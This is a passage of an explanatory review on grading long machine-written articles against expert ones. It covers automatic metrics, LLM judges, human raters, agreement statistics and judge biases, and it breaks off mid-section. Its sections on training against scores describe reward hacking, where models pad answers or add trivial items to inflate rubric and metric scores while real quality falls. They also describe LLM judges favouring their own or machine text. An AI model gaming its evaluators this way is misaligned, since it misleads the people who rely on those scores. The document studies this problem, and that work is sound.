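# Grading machine-written articles against expert-written ones: automatic metrics and professional judgement

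## What is being graded, and by whom

Language models now write encyclopedia articles, literature reviews and research reports thousands of words long. Evaluators can score these texts automatically or ask qualified people to read them, and the two methods sometimes give opposite results. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 researchers compare anonymised literature reviews on topics within their fields. The researchers' votes on overall usefulness gave drafts by human experts a rating of 1668.8 and drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a rating of 1449.1. When the language model Qwen3-235B chose between drafts instead, the human drafts received a rating of 310 and the GPT-5.2 drafts a rating of 2490.

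This is a ranking reversal, in which an automatic metric ranks machine text above expert text and expert reviewers rank it below. An automatic metric is any procedure that scores a text without a person reading it. One kind is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to do the scoring, as Qwen3-235B was here. Other judge models in the same study came closer to the experts' ranking, so the result depends on which model is used as the judge.

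### Why long factual text is hard to grade

Long-form factual text is writing of several paragraphs or more that informs its reader and can be checked. It has no answer key. In an example from *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026), the question is which traditional dishes use a given ingredient, and two answers that name different dishes can be equally good. An account of how an everyday object reached its modern form is faulty if the milestones are in the wrong order, even if each one is correct.

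Errors are also sparse. Suppose a report makes 300 factual claims and three of them are false. The report is 99% accurate, and a reviewer who checks thirty claims at random has a 73% chance of finding nothing wrong, although one of the three errors might be enough to discredit the report. Reviewers can rarely check everything. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a single claim in such a report can take hours to verify, and one report may contain hundreds.

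Other qualities can only be judged across the whole article, such as what the writer chose to include, how much room each point got and how the parts fit together. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemist's question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The machine's answer ran to about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of it on general software syntax, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem the chemist had asked about. Human graders gave it 5.87, while the LLM judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26.

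### Automatic metrics

The older metrics are reference-based, which means they compare the text being graded with a reference text that a person wrote. Reference-free metrics use only the task and the text being graded.

The simplest metrics measure word overlap. BLEU, developed for machine translation in 2002, counts how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in the reference, and penalises very short output. *ROUGE* (2004) did something similar for summaries but emphasised recall, which is how much of the human summary appears in the machine's. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the weakness of this approach with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning, because the first shares two words with the reference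 and the second shares only one.

Embedding similarity addresses this problem. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the sentence around it, so "imported" can have an embedding close to that of "foreign". BERTScore then pairs each word in one text with its closest match in the other. Recall is the average similarity between each word in the reference and its best match in the candidate. Precision is the same average taken over the candidate's words, and the final score combines the two. Paraphrasing no longer lowers the score much, but negation may not either. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of metric families, that two sentences with opposite meanings can be scored as similar, and that these metrics fail to capture the relations between sentences in long text.

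A learned metric predicts the grade a person would give. *BLEURT* (2020) takes a language model, trains it on large amounts of synthetic data and then tunes it on a few thousand human ratings. Given a reference and a new sentence, it estimates the rating. A metric trained on ratings of one kind of text may not predict ratings of another well, and the training examples have mostly been short.

In all three families, an expert's article used as the reference matches itself perfectly, so a machine's article cannot score higher. A fair test of whether a machine writes as well as an expert needs a second human text, or a metric that needs no reference.

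LLM judges can work with or without a reference text. The prompt may ask them to score one text, choose between two or rank several, and it may include a list of criteria. In the simplest version, the judge receives two literature reviews and picks the better one. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested such judges against expert verdicts on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens. The best combination of model and prompt, Qwen3-Max with a reference supplied, reached an average accuracy of 0.67, where guessing between two texts would give about 0.5. They also tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but newer models are already in use.

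In rubric grading, a person or an LLM judge marks the text against a written list of criteria, such as "mentions at least two of the following seven dishes". The rubrics from Chen and colleagues at Meta sort these checks into three tiers of importance, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Within a tier, each check earns 1 point if met, 0.5 if partly met, 0 if missing and −2 if the answer contradicts it. The tier's score is the total points divided by the number of checks, with each contradiction counted as two checks. An answer with six checks met, two partly met and two missing scores 7/10, or 0.70. If one of the omissions were a false statement instead, the score would drop to 5/11, about 0.45. Someone chose the −2 penalty, and every rubric score depends on similar decisions about what matters and how much. When a rubric lists facts that a good answer should contain, the text's factual coverage is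 the share of those facts it includes.

Claim-by-claim fact checking starts from the text being graded. The program splits the text into separate statements ("Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903", "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911"), searches for evidence on each and reports the share that the evidence supports. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) places LongFact, SAFE and VeriScore in this line of work, and traces the later move towards rubrics that also cover sourcing, reasoning and structure. The move came about because fact checking alone gives full marks to a text that says little, as long as all of it is true.

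Citation checking is narrower and tests only whether the cited source backs the sentence that cites it. A text's citation support is the share of its cited statements that pass. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, use two related measures: citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. If a report makes ten claims and the citations fully support eight, recall is 80%; if fifteen of its twenty citations support their claims, precision is 75%. Neither figure measures truth because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the source itself may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

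### Human graders and how to ask them

A crowd worker does small paid tasks online and usually has no special knowledge of the subject. A trained rater has studied a set of guidelines and practised on sample texts. A domain expert is qualified in the subject of the text, while a professional editor judges for a living whether prose is fit to publish and may know little about the subject. A rater's qualifications matter here, not how they were hired. Hwang and colleagues found their five experts, four of whom had PhDs, on the freelance marketplace Upwork.

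The same study also separated near-experts, who picked questions close to their own field, from deep experts, who wrote questions on topics they knew intimately. The automatic score agreed with the near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and with the deep experts' on 57.3%. With only 60 and 75 pairs, that gap could be due to chance. But Oliva and colleagues report a larger comparison, over 20 datasets, in which language models' scores also agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. A claim that a metric "agrees with humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how expert those humans were.

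There are two main ways to ask reviewers for a judgement. On a rating scale, the reviewer grades each text, say from 1 to 5. The grade describes that text on its own but depends on how strict the reviewer is. In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer says which of two texts is better, and may be allowed to call a tie. People find this easier because they don't need an exact definition of a 4, and it brings out small differences. It is still slow with long texts. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. The preferred text may also still be bad, so Zhao and colleagues gave their reviewers four options: A, B, tie and "both bad".

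### From many comparisons to one number

Elo ratings, first devised for chess, condense many pairwise comparisons into one score per competitor. If A and B are the two ratings, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a 400-point lead means a chance of 10/11, about 91%. In the opening case, the experts' ratings of 1668.8 for human drafts and 1449.1 for GPT-5.2 correspond to a 78% chance that a human draft beats one by GPT-5.2. With Qwen3-235B's ratings, that chance is about four in a million.

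Only differences between ratings on the same leaderboard are meaningful, so ratings from different leaderboards cannot be compared. Zhao and colleagues' human drafts are rated 1668.8 in the main ranking and 1912.2 in a side study with other competitors. The win probabilities calculated from ratings are also only as accurate as the fitted model. GPT-5.2 was the strongest machine in the main ranking, and the formula gives it a 22% chance of beating a human draft, so the machines together should win no more than 22% of decisive matches. They won 208 of 904, or 23.0%. This small discrepancy is a reason to report the raw win rate alongside the rating.

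### Agreement between graders

Inter-rater agreement measures how often two graders reach the same verdict. Raw agreement is simply the share of cases in which they do. Its defect is that two graders who both lean the same way will often agree by accident, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Suppose two editors each judge the same 100 pairs of articles, one human and one machine, and each prefers the human article 80 times. They agree that the human article is better in 70 pairs and that the machine's is better in 10, so raw agreement is 80%. If they had the same preferences but judged independently, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs by chance. Kappa is therefore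 (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each editor had instead preferred the human article half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

Ties make published agreement figures harder to compare. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner, which gave a raw agreement of 55.0%. A more lenient rule for those cases raised the figure to 82.9% for the same verdicts.

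### Three different questions

Much confusion about these results comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

Pairwise comparisons and automatic metrics work best for judging which of two systems is better on average, because errors on single texts partly cancel out over many. In Hwang and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between the automatic score and the experts' preferences (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. A metric can therefore be fairly useful for choosing which system to buy even if it is a poor guide to the quality of an individual report.

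Ranking machine systems against each other does not show whether any of them matches an expert. That requires comparison with a human text, and the result depends on who wrote the text, for what purpose and with how much effort. A grader that ranks machines as experts do may still disagree with experts about how human writing compares. In *LitReview Arena*, Qwen3-235B ranked the nine machine systems on overall usefulness in almost the same order as the experts, with two pairs of neighbours swapped, but it placed the human drafts eighth out of ten, while the experts placed them first.

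Deciding whether a text is good enough to publish requires a fixed standard. Comparing two texts does not supply one, since both may be publishable or neither. The experts who voted on overall usefulness in Zhao and colleagues were choosing which draft a researcher would rather have as a starting point, a much lower bar than publication. Publication standards also tend not to be a simple sum of separate scores. *FinReportBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, follows the order in which professionals review such documents and does not let later strengths fully make up for a failure at an earlier stage, whereas a plain average would let good prose offset a wrong figure. In the studies that Oliva and colleagues review, the older reference-based metrics identified weak systems fairly well but had trouble telling medium output from good. A low score from one of these metrics may therefore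 be grounds for sending a text back, but a high score is not grounds for publishing it.

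## Why a metric can score a machine's article above an expert's

In *LitReview Arena*, Qwen3-235B's judgements of the machines largely matched the experts', and it was wrong mainly about the human drafts. A metric can make that mistake in four known ways, and more than one can affect the same grade.

### A reference-free metric is also a text generator

Let M(x, y) be the score that a reference-free metric gives to a text y written for a task x. A language model does something very similar when it writes: it gives each possible continuation of its prompt a score, and a search procedure looks for a continuation that scores well. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, conclude that any such metric is in effect a writer too. Somewhere among all possible texts is the one with the highest score,

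y* = argmax over y of M(x, y)

and a developer can search for it without any human text to aim at. If y* does not resemble expert writing, systems that get closer to y* will gain points while moving away from what an expert would write.

This argument alone does not show that a metric is flawed, because a flawless metric would also have a highest-scoring text, which would be the best one. We also need to know what the top-scoring texts of real metrics look like, and Deutsch and colleagues examined those of three metrics.

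Prism-src, a metric for translations, runs a translation model and reports the average log-probability the model gives to the words of the text. If the model gives each word of a four-word phrase a probability of 0.8, the average natural logarithm is −0.22. If an expert replaces the last word with an exact technical term that the model gives a probability of 0.02, the average drops to −1.15, whether or not the term is correct.

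One of the paper's examples is a German sentence about a man who is not ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both tomcat and hangover. The human translation, "quite a hangover", scores −1.6. The metric's own translation model, searching for its best output, produces "one powerful cat", which gets a better score of −0.4.

Deutsch and colleagues checked how common this was using the entries to a 2019 machine translation contest, with 10 to 20 systems in each of 18 language pairs, and two collections of machine-written news summaries. For German to English, only one system scored below the human translations on Prism-src. They tested the summaries with QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and from the summary and checks whether each text answers the questions generated from the other. Nearly all the summarisation systems scored above the human summaries.

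The third metric, COMET-QE, predicts how people would rate a translation. The researchers had an existing translation system produce a list of candidates for each sentence and kept the one COMET-QE scored highest. Without further training, this method scored 0.478 for German to English, compared with 0.347 for the best contest entry. But the chosen translations were often average or worse on metrics such as BLEURT, which compare a translation with a human one.

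Human translations did better on COMET-QE than on Prism-src, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training data. Prism-src was trained on the same kind of data as the translation systems it grades, and QuestEval weights its questions with a model trained on the same news dataset as the summarisers. Both metrics may therefore give higher scores to the patterns that these systems learn to produce. COMET-QE was trained on people's ratings, including ratings of human translations, but the reranking showed that it was still easy to exploit.

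The paper also used BERTScore to measure how similar each system's output was to the metric's own best output. This similarity correlated with Prism-src scores at 0.95 on average and with COMET-QE scores at 0.92. Grading with these metrics is therefore close to measuring a text's similarity to the metric's own best output, and a text that is better than that output loses points for differing from it.

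Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of this evidence. It comes from one translation dataset and two summarisation datasets. Nobody rated the reranked texts, so the judgement that they were mediocre rests on other metrics. They considered it very likely that the human references were better than the machine output, but did not measure this. They also discuss an earlier study of Prism-src, by Agrawal and colleagues, which found no sign that resemblance lifted systems above their proper rank. The argument extends to an LLM judge that sees only the task and the article, but finding out how far such a judge favours machine prose requires experiments on the judges themselves.

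### A second expert does not match the first

Supplying a reference text removes that problem and brings in another. Take three invented sentences on scurvy. A historian's is the reference:

*Scurvy killed many sailors on long voyages until the navy issued lemon juice.*

A machine writes:

*Scurvy killed many sailors on long voyages until the navy issued fresh water.*

A physician writes:

*Without vitamin C the body cannot make sound collagen, and sailors bled from old wounds.*

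The machine's sentence has a recall of 85% because it contains 11 of the reference's 13 words, even though it is false. The physician's sentence is true and explains more, but its recall is 15% because it shares only "the" and "sailors" with the reference.

A metric based on embeddings can recognise synonyms, but the physician chose different facts from the historian. No measure of similarity to the historian's article can give credit for a good choice that the historian did not make. A rubric drawn from that article has the same defect, since the physician would fail a criterion such as "mentions lemon juice".

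A machine is less exposed to this because it tends to make the most common choice, which is close to most references. The best-known case is the 2015 MSCOCO contest, in which programs described photographs in a sentence. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes the Google system that shared first place. In an earlier version of that system, the caption rated most probable was a word-for-word copy of one in the training data 80% of the time.

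On the contest's automatic metrics, human captions came 13th out of 16 on BLEU and 11th on ROUGE. They came 6th on CIDEr, an overlap measure that gives more weight to distinctive phrases, and 3rd on METEOR, which also accepts synonyms. Even with forty human captions per photograph as references, the human entry did not come first on any of these metrics. Human judges rated 63.8% of its captions as equal to or better than a human caption. The highest figure among the top five machine entries was 27.3%, for the Google system. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), the paper that presented the dataset and its scoring server, had already warned that people may find two very different captions equally good.

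Two good articles on scurvy can differ far more than two good captions, because a caption is one sentence about one picture, while the writer of an article decides hundreds of times what to include and in what order. The contest doesn't measure how much worse the problem becomes at that length, but there is no reason to expect it to shrink.

### Counting claims rewards length

Claim-by-claim fact checking avoids both problems, but developers have to add a measure of quantity to keep very short texts from getting full marks. The usual one is F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the LongFact questions and the SAFE fact checker. Following the definition in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), let S be the number of supported claims in a text and N the number of unsupported ones:

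precision = S / (S + N)

recall@K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims a text needs to earn full recall. The formula needs such a number because, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, it is usually impossible to list every claim an ideal long answer should contain.

Suppose an expert writes a tight article with 60 claims, all of them supported, and a machine writes a long one with 200 claims, of which 170 are supported and 30 are not. The result depends on K:

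| Article | Supported claims | Precision | F1@178 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 60 of 60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Machine's | 170 of 200 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The article with 30 unsupported claims wins easily when K is 178 but loses when K is 64. Both values are in use. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for factual errors, cites LongFact results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets K at the median number of claims in the answers of the models being tested. For a full score, an expert graded this way needs as many supported claims as a typical machine answer has claims of any kind, whether or not the subject calls for them.

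The formula also rewards guessing. While S is below K, it simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. For the expert at 0.50, any claim with more than about a one in four chance of being right would raise the expected score. If the expert added 100 claims and half of them were wrong, the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.65, though no editor would accept 50 wrong claims to gain 50 right ones.

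The metric also counts every claim equally, whether it is the central finding or a person's date of birth. *FactReasoner* (2025) notes that the definitions assume pieces of information in the source material do not conflict or overlap. On a disputed question they do conflict, and weighing them is much of an expert's job.

### Training on the score

Developers often build the machine with the metric in mind, though the effects described above could occur even if they didn't. They use automatic scores to filter training data, to reward a model during training and to pick one output from several candidates. When they then evaluate the system with the same metric or a related one, the result is what Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

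A simple model shows why the score then rises faster than quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers whatever raises the score without making the text better, such as wordiness or flattery. Suppose a developer generates many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If there is no noise, and quality and bias are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, half of that draft's lead over the average draft comes from quality, on average, and half from bias. A 10-point gain in the score then includes a 5-point gain in quality. If the standard deviation of bias is twice that of quality, the gain in quality is only 2 points.

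Quality still rises in this example, but it can fall when the features that earn bias points make the article worse, as padding does. Gao and colleagues demonstrated such a fall in 2023. According to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), optimising a model against a learned reward beyond a certain point lowers its score from a second reward model that stands in for the true goal.

Choosing outputs with a metric can inflate that metric's scores, and translation research offers the clearest measurements of this effect. Pombal and colleagues had a model produce 20 candidate translations of each text from English into Chinese and used COMET, a learned metric, to choose among them. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF, which counts overlapping runs of characters, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. When an LLM judge was used in the same way for Chinese to English, its own average rating rose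 from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF both fell. Evaluating with a different metric only partly solves the problem, because the scores of related metrics are inflated too. Pombal and colleagues also found the distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings.

A larger test followed at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation. In August the organisers published automatic rankings in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) and warned that these might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) published the human results in November in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They report that Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had used two automatic metrics as its training reward, led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair. For English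 to Icelandic, translators with 3 to 25 years of experience gave it 63.2 out of 100, compared with 87.5 for the human translation and 77.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT again came first on the metrics, but bilingual raters gave it 3.2, against 78.5 for the human translation. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect the task called for, an error that metrics without a reference would probably miss. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training reward may have caused Shy-hunyuan-MT's overall drop from the metric ranking to the human ranking, but they did not run the experiment that would confirm it.

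Developers now train systems that write research reports in much the same way. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a system trained to maximise the rubric score a judge model gives its answers. The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also covers format, citations and tool use, but gives the most weight to the rubric score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write the rubrics, uses them as rewards and reports gains on DeepResearch Bench, a public test of such systems. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), that test uses a judge model to draw up criteria for each task, decide their weights and score the report. The training reward and the final grade therefore have almost the same form.

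That closeness does not prove that the scores are inflated. The evidence that training on rubrics can inflate scores comes from shorter answers, many of them medical. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on rubric scores, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

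The way the rubrics are weighted may be one reason. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted material. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should mention, but listing every way it could mislead is nearly impossible. The study shows a correlation, and all its graders were models, but the result resembles the F1@K problem in that the rubric rewards what the writer adds and barely penalises the harm those additions do.

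When a metric adds up criteria, a writer can make up for one omission with several trivial additions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training the model, Qwen3-4B, on this reward raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

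Here too a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the grading, so the scores reflected the physicians' standards but not their judgement. Length did not fully explain the drop, since cutting the answers by 42% did not restore the lost points. Requiring groups of the same criteria to be met together recovered about a third of the lost points. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, saw a similar trade-off within the rubric score, with some components falling steadily as the total rose during training.

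### When the higher score is deserved

These explanations matter only when the expert's text is better, and sometimes it is not. In the 2025 translation contest, human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. For English to Chinese, professional translators and linguists gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 88.2 and the human translation 82.1. A metric that ranked this system above the human translator would have been right for Chinese but badly wrong for Icelandic. Kocmi and colleagues add that the human translations, though professional, were not necessarily checked as a published or sworn translation would be, and that the raters' stylistic preferences may have influenced the scores.

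Training on a score can also bring real improvement. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred translations that a metric had helped to select. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the same kind of training that had made the medical answers worse to a model for writing tasks. Two LLM judges, without a rubric, preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in almost every pair. They may have preferred it because it was better written, or because it had more of the features that LLM judges reward.

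Comparing two judges' scores during training is one way to tell whether a model has learned to exploit the judge that rewards it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a model's answers every 20 training steps, once with the judge that supplies the reward and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge were always too generous by the same amount, its scores would be higher but follow the same trend. So if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model has learned to exploit the training judge.

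This test can miss two problems when one of the texts is human. If both judges share a weakness that training exploits, their scores can rise together without any improvement in quality. And if a judge adds two points to every machine text, whether from early or late in training, the scores won't diverge, but the judge could still rank the machine's article above the expert's.

Testing for both standing bias and optimisation against the score requires expert readers and an expert-written article. Experts who do not know which text is which compare the human article with one from an early version of the system and one from a late version. If the late version beats the human article on the metric and also wins most of the experts' votes, its higher score is justified. If it wins only on the metric, the metric is at fault. A lead already present in the early version suggests a standing bias,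 while one that grew during training as the experts' votes stayed flat suggests optimisation against the score. Someone without access to early versions can generate twenty articles from the finished system and ask experts to compare the highest-scoring article with one picked at random.

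## Experiments on what sways an automated judge

Qwen3-235B ranked the human drafts near the bottom in *LitReview Arena*, possibly because of their wording, formatting or length, or because of real faults. Researchers try to separate these causes by varying one feature of a text and recording how the LLM judge's verdict changes. Most use short texts, because keeping everything else equal is much easier in a 100-word summary than in an article.

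### Human or machine authorship

In 2023 Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, in which GPT-4 reasons through a list of criteria and fills in a form with scores. In the same paper, they cautioned that such judges might be biased towards text written by language models.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with length held nearly constant. From two public collections of articles with human summaries, they took the 562 articles whose summary had 95 to 105 words, and asked language models for summaries of about 100 words. Nine small models, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, then read the article and picked the better summary. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the result counted as a tie unless it picked the same summary both times. The experiment produced more than 94,000 judgements.

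The judges rarely chose the human summary. Every judge except the smallest preferred the machine's summary most strongly when the two summaries shared the least wording, measured as the average of four BLEU and ROUGE scores. As the overlap grew, ties became more common, and the judge Mistral 7B picked the machine's summary less than 25% of the time once the score passed 0.5. The preference for machine summaries extended even to those written by a model with 1 billion parameters.

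Part of this pattern would appear even with an unbiased judge, because when two summaries are nearly identical, the order in which they are shown decides the choice. This does not explain why the human summary rarely won at any level of overlap. The experiment cannot show that the judges were wrong, because nobody rated the summaries. It also cannot show whether the judges preferred the machine's style or the facts it selected, since two summaries that share little wording usually differ in both. The judges were also far weaker than today's best models.

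Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, added human readers. They had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write new versions of three kinds of text. For 109 products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of facts, and each model wrote a description from the list. For 100 scientific papers, the models wrote an abstract after reading the rest of the paper. For 250 films, the models received only the title and year, and the human text was a plot summary from Wikipedia. The same five models then recommended one product, paper or film from each pair of human and machine texts, seeing the pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each text.

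| Text | Machine writer | People choosing the machine's version | Models choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues measure bias as how much more often models chose machine text than people did. For GPT-4's text, that gap is 53 points for products, 17 for abstracts and 12 for films. Products are the only category in which the models' preference was clearly the opposite of people's. For abstracts, the closest of the three to long factual writing, people also preferred GPT-4's version, but less strongly than the models did.

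Six assistants per dataset make a rough baseline, and they were not experts in the papers' subjects. Both they and the models were also choosing what to buy, read or watch, not judging which text was better. On the other hand, a model's tendency to pick whichever text comes first may hide some of its bias toward machine text. Suppose a model picks the first text 80% of the time, and in the remaining 20% picks the machine's text nine times out of ten. If each pair is shown in both orders, its measured preference for machine text is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, although it chooses machine text 90% of the time when order doesn't decide.

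### A judge's own text, or any machine's

Using a judge from a different company than the writer avoids the problem only if judges favour their own text in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with the data from *AI–AI bias*. He estimated how popular each writer was across all the judges and how strongly each judge favoured machine text, then checked whether judges chose their own text more often than those two estimates predicted. They did so by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no such effect. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

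A judge from another company would therefore have helped very little in that experiment. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the answer matters to his business.

Other experiments do find self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Żatuchin reports that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked it to self-recognition in 2024, using three models that judged summaries. Later tests by two other groups found no consistent ability across ten models to recognise their own text. Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that judges give higher scores to text they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it. This applies most clearly to a model's own output, but it may also apply to other models' output, which would lead judges to favour machine prose without recognising it. The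 explanation resembles the argument about Prism-src, the translation metric that rewards probable words.

Some reported self-preference also disappears on closer inspection. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, traced an apparent case to two judges with inflated ratings and to real differences in the quality of what the models had selected. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a stricter test for questions with right answers. It compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer by another model of similar ability. On hard questions a judge may favour a wrong answer by mistake, whichever model wrote it, and the comparison subtracts those mistakes. Żatuchin reports that only about half of the previously published cases still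 showed self-preference under this test.

Newer models still favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. The size of the effect did not match the quality of the answers. The two GPT judges favoured themselves most, although their answers came second and fourth overall. These comparisons were between machine-written answers, so they cannot show how an expert's article would fare.

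### Formatting

Human and machine articles often reach a judge in different formatting. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) noticed by accident how this affects scores while testing a system that writes encyclopedia articles, described in *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation*. The human Wikipedia articles in their dataset scored poorly for interest and organisation, but the scraped versions contained stray markup, disjointed text and tables. As a check, they had GPT-4o turn the tables and lists into prose and remove empty or broken sections. They then graded the articles again on five-point scales with Prometheus-2, a small model trained for grading.

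After the light reformatting, the average score for interest rose from 3.64 to 4.46 and the score for organisation from 3.71 to 4.13, while focus rose only from 4.78 to 4.91. Without this check, an evaluator might have attributed flaws introduced by the scraper to Wikipedia's editors. But GPT-4o also wrote new sentences to replace the tables, so the higher scores may reflect the tidier layout, GPT-4o's prose or both. No person rated either version. A script that removed the markup but kept the editors' sentences unchanged would have separated the effect of the layout from that of the prose.

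*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolated the effect of formatting more cleanly. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (the markup for headings, bullet points and bold type). Because the same model wrote both, authorship could not affect the verdict. Five judges compared each pair in both orders. Soumik scored their preference as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge chose markdown every time.

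| Judge | All questions | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.45 |

Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use, so Soumik and a volunteer also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the automated judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 53%.

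Two people are too few for a strong baseline, especially when one is the author and could see which version was which. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs. With 60 human verdicts and 30 pairs per judge, a 17-point gap could be chance, but a 40-point gap is much too large to be. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before deciding, the preference fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With either judge, an expert's plain paragraphs would still start at a disadvantage against a machine's headings and bullet points.

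### The name on the file

A judge might also respond to being told who the author is. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models to grade the writing in four of his own texts, 340 to 2,915 words long, from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, which was either neutral or named one of two people (Sergey or Chen) or one of three models (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each judge graded every combination of text and filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all.

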